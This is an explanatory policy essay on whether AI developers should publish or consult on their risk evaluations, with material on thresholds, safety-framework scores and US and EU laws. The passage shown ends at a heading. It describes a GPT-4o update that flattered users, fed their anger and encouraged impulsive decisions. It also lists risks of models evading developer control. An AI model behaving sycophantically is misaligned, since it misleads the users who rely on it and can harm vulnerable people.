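# Should major AI developers have to publish, or consult on, which risks they test their models for?

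## What developers decide when they test a model

Before an AI company releases a powerful model, it tests the model for dangers. Developers use these structured tests, called evaluations, to judge a risk by examining what a model can do or tends to do. One evaluation might check whether a model can break into a computer network. Another might check whether beginners get further with dangerous biology with the model's help. For the most part, the company itself decides which dangers to look for, how to look for them, and what result would be too dangerous.

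Should the law require developers to publish those decisions, and should it require them to seek outside views before the decisions are final? The answers may differ by decision, and telling the public is different from telling a regulator.

The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws identify them by computing power and revenue. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places most of its duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. The computing threshold is already a poor way to identify frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared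 Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer operations than that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier.

Outsiders learn about evaluations mainly from two kinds of document, frameworks and system cards. A framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and manages severe risks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the research organisation METR counted twelve companies with a framework. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, including evaluation results.

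A threshold is the test result, or level of capability, at which a developer must add safeguards, delay or stop, whereas risk tolerance is the most risk, in likelihood and severity, that someone has decided to accept. Older industries often express risk tolerance as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly base their thresholds on what a model can do, using capability as a stand-in for risk. This leaves out factors such as how many people would try to misuse the model and what else would stop them.

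### The choices, in order

The developer first lists the risks it will assess, a step risk managers call scoping. Most developers' frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but they differ in which other risks they cover. When METR compared the frameworks in December 2025, Google DeepMind's also listed harmful manipulation and misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend), while Meta's listed only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. If a risk is not on the list, the developer has no threshold for it and no planned test that could delay a release.

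"Biological weapons" is too broad to test, so the developer also has to choose a threat model, which specifies who would misuse the AI, what they already know, and which steps they would have to complete. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In one, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, use AI to make a known weapon. In the other, a well-funded team uses AI to make a new weapon that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model could give dangerous help to the first group but be useless to the second. In cybersecurity, as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out, companies often don't specify whether they have a novice or an expert in mind, and a test that ignores experts can understate the danger.

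For each route to harm, the developer also needs a baseline to measure what the model adds. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Other developers compare a new model with their own previous one or with a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when the baseline moves like this, the total risk can rise in small steps without anyone noticing.

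Developers also choose how to test for a risk. They can give the model written questions, hire experts to try to get dangerous help from it (red-teaming), or run an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. These methods can give different results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. Leading models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests, yet access to them made no significant difference to how many novices completed the core tasks.

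Some judgements rest on much less evidence. When Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because the model had maxed out most of the formal tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

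A model's score also depends on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities, which is called elicitation. They can allow one attempt or many, supply good or poor tools, and leave the safety filters on or take them off. In the change log for its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. The issue came up again in one design task used to test Claude Mythos 5.1, where the human participants had two to three hours and the model was limited to one million tokens (fragments of words), worth about $50. An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources and said the test might have understated the model's abilities. The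 reviewers still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion.

The threshold a developer chooses can change whether a model is judged to pose a risk. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), a team at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, had 527 novices plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. Some had an unreleased model and others had only ordinary internet search, and experts graded the plans without knowing which were which. Under one criterion, the model crossed the threshold if experts rated at least 10% of the sampled conversations as expert-level instruction, and it did so in all four domains. Under another, it had to improve the plans by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when novices started from scratch and when they revised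 an earlier plan. It crossed that threshold only in the radiological domain.

The wording of a threshold can matter as much as numbers do. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that can "significantly help" attackers. In May 2026 the company changed it to cover models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, with the stated aim of tracking the threat better. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company wrote in its August risk report that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Those models would probably have met the old one.

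Finally, the developer decides what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Amazon responded by retraining its model and updating its content filters, and the model was under the thresholds when retested. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR examined include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. Developers can change these commitments. Anthropic at first promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following unilaterally.

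### An invented example

The following trial is made up. A developer wants to know whether its model helps beginners with a hazardous laboratory task. It asks 40 novices to plan the task, 20 with the model and 20 with only the internet. Experts judge that eight people in the model group succeed and five in the other group do. The developer divides one success rate by the other:

(8 ÷ 20) ÷ (5 ÷ 20) = 0.40 ÷ 0.25 = 1.6

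A ratio of 1.6 stops the release if the developer's rule is to stop at 1.5 or more, but not if the rule is to stop at 2 or more. The threshold therefore determines whether the model is released, and a developer that sets it after seeing the result can choose the outcome it prefers.

Groups of twenty are also too small to show much. If one more novice in the model group had failed, the ratio would have been 1.4 and the model would have passed under both rules. If one fewer had succeeded without the model, the ratio would have been 2 and the model would have failed under both. Even if the model made no difference and the same 13 people would have succeeded in either group, a random split would put eight or more of them in the model group about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from about 0.6 to about 4.

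So the developer also has to decide what to do with an unclear result. It would release this model, whatever the threshold, if its rule is to stop a release only when the difference is statistically significant, but would withhold it if its rule is to release only when the data rule out a doubling of the success rate.

A larger trial does not necessarily fix this, especially when few people succeed. In the laboratory study by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, against 5 of 76 without. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes thresholds of both 1.5 and 2, even though the trial was nearly four times the size of the invented one. Developers have also run much smaller trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) records groups of eight to ten people in an Anthropic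 trial on planning to acquire a bioweapon.

### From publishing to approval

Legislators could open these choices to outsiders by imposing any of several duties. Here they are from weakest to strongest, applied to the invented trial.

1. Publish the risk list. The developer announces that it tests for help with hazardous laboratory work, along with whatever else it tests for.
2. Publish the list with reasons for exclusions. If it does not test for, say, mass manipulation, it explains why.
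3. Publish the test plan before testing. It commits in public to 20 people per group, the internet as the baseline, and a threshold of 1.5.
4. Invite comments on the plan. A statistician can write in to point out that 20 people per group are too few.
5. Answer the comments. The developer has to enlarge the groups or explain why it will not.
6. Obtain approval. The trial, or the release that depends on it, cannot go ahead until a regulator accepts the plan.

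A publication duty is a legal requirement to make evaluation choices public, before or after the tests. If a developer publishes its threshold only when it publishes the results, readers can check whether the results meet the threshold, but they cannot tell whether the developer chose it to fit. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues recommend fixing the criteria before collecting data.

A consultation duty legally requires a developer to invite outside views on its evaluation choices before settling them, and to respond to those views. It is separate from a duty to publish. A developer could post its full plan on the morning testing begins without consulting anyone, or it could show a draft to a dozen biologists under a confidentiality agreement and reply to each of them without publishing anything.

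Who receives the information is a separate question. A law could require the developer to publish all of it, give it only to a regulator, or publish some and give the rest only to the regulator. In the invented trial, the developer might publish the group sizes, the baseline and the threshold, but give the laboratory task and the novices' plans only to the regulator, because they could help someone who wanted to do harm.

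## What developers test for now, and how they explain it

Twelve companies already publish safety frameworks, and laws in California and the EU now require some of them to do so. A new duty to publish or consult would be worthwhile only where those frameworks leave something out.

The most detailed study of the gaps comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The scale ran from 0%, for a framework that does not mention a practice, to 100%, for one that describes it in exemplary detail. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a loose one ("we may consider"). Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores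 for consistency. The team then averaged the scores, weighting the criteria by importance.

The median company scored 18%. A company that copied the best framework on every criterion would score 54%, so much stronger commitments already exist in the industry, scattered across different documents. Stelling and colleagues gave these scores:

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
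|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
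| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

### Missing reasons

Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four areas of risk, usually some combination of weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over the AI. Most do not say why they leave out other risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10% for explaining what they had excluded. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk but do not explain how the excluded risks fail to meet them. Cohere, which came last overall, does give a reason that outsiders can dispute. It leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating models because it considers the research on them too immature, with few clear accounts of how the harm would come about.

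The frameworks contain even less on how a company would notice a danger that nobody there had thought of. Nine companies scored 0% for a process to find new kinds of risk before release, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Meta does better on risks that emerge after release. It describes periodic workshops with experts and promises to design new tests for the threats they identify, but does not say how often the workshops happen.

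The companies also say little about their risk tolerance. xAI's figure for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But no company says how likely such an event would have to be before the company held back a model, and none of the twelve documents has a numerical limit like aviation's.

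Every company except Google DeepMind scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning that it draws on published research and industry forums. Some developers have asked members of the public how their models should behave, but their frameworks do not describe asking them how much risk to accept.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, taken from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so a low score does not show that a company is careless. They also scored written commitments rather than practice, so a company that tests thoroughly but writes little about it will score badly. Companies can also fail to do what they wrote. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a system card. The study also did not judge whether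 the commitments were any good, so a company could earn a high score for a clearly defined threshold that was far too high to catch a dangerous model.

SaferAI also has an interest in the results. It helped write G42's framework, which came third, and one of the study's authors led the earlier paper that the criteria come from. Other raters disagree with its rankings. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in the table above, but AI Lab Watch, which also considered what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The overall percentages are therefore best treated as rough. The finding that most companies don't explain their exclusions is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the weights and anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

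The table shows what companies had written by late 2025, and some of the documents have changed since then. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and OpenAI published an additional framework in May 2026.

### How risk lists change

Developers can freely revise their lists of risks, as their treatment of manipulation shows. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; model autonomy; and persuasion, meaning the danger that a model could talk people into changing their beliefs or actions. The company also promised to look for "unknown unknowns". In an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still named persuasion and unknown unknowns among the risks its framework covered.

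Two months later it took persuasion off the list. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways: through the rules it writes for its models' behaviour, through limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. It would now track a capability only if the risk met five criteria. As OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines them, the risk must be:

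- plausible, with an identifiable path from the model to the harm;
- measurable, with tests that closely track the potential for harm;
- severe, by the definition given above;
- net new, meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, so that there would be no time or no way to put it right.

These are reasonable things to ask about a risk, and publishing them was better than publishing only a list of risks. But the announcement did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. OpenAI could almost certainly measure persuasion at least to some extent, since it had been publishing persuasion ratings in its system cards and had rated its GPT-4.5 model "medium" as recently as that February. Perhaps the company thought that society would have time to respond to a persuasive model.

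Under its old framework, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk (Fortune, 2025), so a high enough persuasion rating could have stopped a release. The new framework had no persuasion rating. The same revision moved nuclear threats, radiological threats and self-replication into a category of risks that OpenAI researches without setting the thresholds it uses for tracked risks. According to Fortune, some safety experts praised the clearer categories and the attention to emerging threats, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, raised concerns.

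Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind said it built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. Within five months, two leading developers had made opposite decisions about much the same danger, and neither needed anyone else's agreement.

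In May 2026, OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk, this time in a separate document called the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers cybersecurity, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the four risks that the EU's code of practice tells companies to assess. OpenAI said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and announced no change to that framework's list. This is decent evidence that an outside list can change which risks a developer writes down, but weaker evidence that it can change what the developer tests for, since OpenAI may have been studying manipulation all along.

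Putting a risk on the main list has consequences. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but no finding about persuasion could trigger this requirement.

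When Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework, it also made several thresholds vaguer, as Stelling and colleagues found by comparing the new version with the previous one. One threshold had concerned a model that could speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates". It also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose, so a rival's lower standards could help to justify a release.

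xAI changed its framework in a similar way between February and August 2025. The earlier draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, and the final version did not. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds that the final version dropped. In between, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. That sequence looks bad, but it does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, and without a published explanation nobody outside can tell.

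Anthropic was more open about a bigger retreat. When it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, it published a long explanation, so even readers who disagreed with the decision could see the reasons for it. Stelling and colleagues cite this explanation as an example for other developers.

### A risk without a test

On 25 April 2025, ten days after revising its framework, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. It also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

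*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what had gone wrong at OpenAI. None of the evaluations the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the problem, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The tests it did run had good results, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

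The trial failed to catch the problem because people tend to like being agreed with, so a test of whether users like a model will favour one that flatters them. OpenAI thought it had made a related mistake in training by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the influence of other signals that had kept flattery in check.

Keeping persuasion on the framework's list would probably not have helped catch sycophancy. Those tests measured whether a model could change someone's mind, and a sycophantic model mostly agrees with what the person already thinks. Sycophancy would also be unlikely to meet OpenAI's five criteria, because it is hardly new and its harm builds slowly. The framework is meant for catastrophes, and OpenAI says its other safety work deals with lesser harms. But in April 2025 that work did not include a release test for sycophancy,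 and OpenAI had no public plan that would have let an outsider spot the omission beforehand.

An outsider might well have spotted the problem, since researchers had been writing about it for years. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had shown that five leading AI assistants were consistently sycophantic, partly because of people's preferences in the training data. The case is a good argument for consultation, but not a perfect one, because OpenAI already knew about the risk. It lacked a test whose result could delay a release, and outside comments would have made a difference only if they had led the company to add one. A duty to answer comments would at least have forced OpenAI to explain why it had no such test.

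OpenAI has since added several sycophancy evaluations. It promised to build them into its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. In the GPT-5 system card, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

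That October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI said it would also test all future models for encouraging emotional reliance and for how they respond to mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. It already tested how they respond to suicide and self-harm. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With around 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people. The figure doesn't measure how many people the chatbot harmed, but it shows how a fault that matters in only a tiny share of conversations could hurt many people without resembling the sudden disasters that frameworks describe.

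The courts are now considering whether ChatGPT caused such harm. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The company faces more than a dozen private suits as well. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

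These are allegations, and they go well beyond one faulty update. But they concern harms that the frameworks mostly leave out. Delusions and self-harm do not appear in METR's comparison of the risks that the twelve frameworks covered in December 2025. The entries closest to ordinary users' experience are Cohere's, for discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, and NVIDIA's, for manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination.

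### What companies report about the tests they run

System cards might cover the everyday harms that frameworks leave out. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, such as studies and leaderboards, nearly all from third parties. It checked them for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly.

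Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They searched for third-party evaluations of each subject and kept only peer-reviewed papers, but counted a developer's report even if it didn't mention the subject. The developers' score is still very low. Only 8% of their reports mentioned working conditions, and outsiders can do little to provide this information because only the company knows whom it employed and on what terms.

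Reporting has also declined in some areas. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. The first figure covers only four models, but Reuel and colleagues found the same decline when they compared successive models from the same company. Scores for bias also fell, from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one. These companies cannot easily say that the information is impossible to produce, since they once published it.

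The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, covers disclosure more broadly. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from their training data to the number of people who use their models. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

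The fall from 58 overstates the decline in disclosure because the two averages measure different things. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions, left only nine unchanged, and deliberately made several harder. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted submitted a report on themselves, down from 74% the year before, and the researchers had to compile reports for six companies, including Anthropic. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

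In the index, Wan and colleagues mainly criticize how little companies disclose about their risk-testing methods. Companies usually publish some results, but they often explain little about how they got them and give too little detail for anyone else to repeat the test. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how far a good score reflects ability rather than the model having already seen the answers.

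A detailed framework also does not guarantee a detailed report on a model. xAI's framework lists five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, and Stelling and colleagues rated that the best published description of its kind. Yet according to Stanford HAI, xAI shared no information about the risks of Grok 3, the model the index examined, or about what it had done to reduce them. A law that required only a framework would still allow developers to withhold this information.

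IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than most do. But its Granite models are much smaller than frontier developers' models, so IBM has fewer dangerous findings and valuable secrets to protect. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

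Reuel and colleagues heard a similar explanation in interviews with ten representatives of commercial and non-profit developers, too few to represent the industry. One said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said that companies left out environmental impacts because they did not want to look bad. According to one commercial developer, evaluations of social impact often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

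## What current laws and pending bills require

State laws in California and New York and the EU's AI Act require frontier developers to document some of their evaluation choices, but none requires developers to consult the public before making those choices. Several US federal proposals would give the government more say, and one would let the public comment on rules that every large developer would have to follow. The laws and proposals differ mainly in who sets the list of risks, what developers must publish, who may redact it, and who must be consulted.

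### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a risk list by defining one term. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

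- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

California's definition sets a much lower threshold than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of casualties. But like the companies' frameworks, it doesn't give a probability. The developer is the first to judge whether a risk is "foreseeable and material".

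The "single incident" requirement would probably exclude a case in which a chatbot encouraged 60 people to harm themselves in 60 separate conversations, however clear the pattern. So most of the harms alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI fall outside the law. A federal draft from June 2026 had no such requirement, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes in comparing it with the state laws.

The second item covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs the model step by step, the attack arguably falls outside the definition because a human is overseeing the model. Yet developers commonly test for this kind of misuse.

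SB 53 also sets a kind of baseline by excluding the risk from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a textbook. The exclusion does not cover information available elsewhere only from other AI models.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds, assesses whether a model crosses them, uses outside evaluators and decides on release. The developer chooses the thresholds, and the law does not require a test plan. In the invented trial of 40 novices, the developer could probably comply without announcing the group sizes, the baseline or the ratio of 1.5 before running the test.

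A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This is an improvement, because if the law had been in force in September 2025, Google DeepMind would probably have had to explain why it made some of its thresholds vaguer. The law would probably not have required OpenAI to explain its decision to drop persuasion, since the statute does not count persuasion as a catastrophic risk.

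The second public document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. By then the developer has finished the tests and decided to release the model. Large developers must summarize in the report their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Some important models may not need a report, because on a literal reading the duty does not cover models below the law's computing threshold. These include most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, though the company can still publish reports on them.

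Large developers also have to assess the risks of using their models inside the company and send summaries, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency. The summaries are confidential. They can cover the period before a model's release, when the company may already be relying on it without outsiders knowing it exists.

Developers make their own redactions, and nobody has to approve them before publication. Developers may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted original for five years.

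SB 53 provides for consultation on which companies the law covers, but not on which risks they test for. Each year the Department of Technology must consider whether to recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", taking into account input from academics, industry and others.

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, so a single fine is unlikely to worry a frontier developer much, and the publicity may be a bigger threat.

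### New York

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed the ban and largely adopted California's definitions and publication duties.

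The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It differs from California's law mainly in how the state supervises developers. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The answers to the four questions are nearly the same as in California. The legislature sets the list of risks through the definition of catastrophic risk, and the developer chooses its tests, publishes its framework and decides what to redact. However, the new office can make rules, and New York law normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and take comments. The public may therefore have some influence on how the state applies the Act, but not on a particular developer's tests.

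Illinois has since enacted its own law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, likewise finds an emerging consensus that developers should have to implement and publish safety frameworks. There is much less consensus on how specific the frameworks must be, and a lack of specificity was the main weakness of those that SaferAI scored.

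### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the Act covers models that SB 53 does not. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements some other way.

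The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also follow a set process to look for other systemic risks, considering broad categories such as threats to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Which other risks a signatory identifies depends on how thoroughly it looks. The fixed list of four was contentious, but it has the advantage that a signatory cannot drop manipulation when it revises its own framework.

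Signatories give the EU's AI Office much more than they give the public. The Office receives the company's full framework within five business days of the company confirming it. It also receives a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. That report explains:

- how the company identified the risks, including its assumptions and uncertainties;
- why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and what would change its mind;
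- the results of its evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each;
- what external evaluators found, or why the company did not use any.

The AI Office could use this material to check much of what a developer did in the invented trial, but a member of the public probably wouldn't learn even the outcome. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a model report must include a high-level description of the results and the safeguards.

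The rules on redaction differ in the same way. A developer may redact the public summary to protect sensitive commercial information or to avoid weakening its safeguards, but it may withhold material from the EU's AI Office only if national security law requires it to. It can therefore cite trade secrets to keep its choices from the public, but not from the regulator. In California, a developer that cites trade secrets can keep the redacted parts of its framework from both unless the state investigates.

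Of these laws, the Code comes closest to requiring developers to consult people. It suggests several ways to gather information about a risk, including expert interviews, surveys, community consultations, literature reviews and web searches. The company chooses which methods suit the risk, so a signatory could comply on this point by reading widely, without consulting anyone.

The regulator's early access also has limits. A company does not need the AI Office's approval for its test plan, and the office may not see the final report until the model goes on sale. The office can demand more information afterwards. From August 2026, the AI Act also lets the European Commission fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that maximum is far higher than California's $1 million.

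### The US executive branch

The federal government has moved towards secret testing. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up voluntary reviews of advanced models, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The order works through existing security agencies such as the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO starts the next phase of AI cybersecurity policy* explains. It focuses on cyber risks, and its benchmarks for them are classified.

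The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The administration has finished a testing framework but has not released it. In early November, it was still refusing to share information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

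Calling the current US approach "voluntary" understates the government's control over model releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the current approach similarly.

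There are sensible reasons to keep a detailed hacking test secret. But keeping the whole framework secret means the public cannot tell which risks the government considers or whether it treats competing companies alike, and cannot comment on the framework.

The administration's approach has since expanded to include developers' own responsibilities. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities dates from September 2026, and a further agreement on 3 December set deadlines for auditors and standards. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor could usefully question a developer's choices in private, but the public would learn nothing from this unless the auditor or the developer published the findings.

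### The FRONTIER Act

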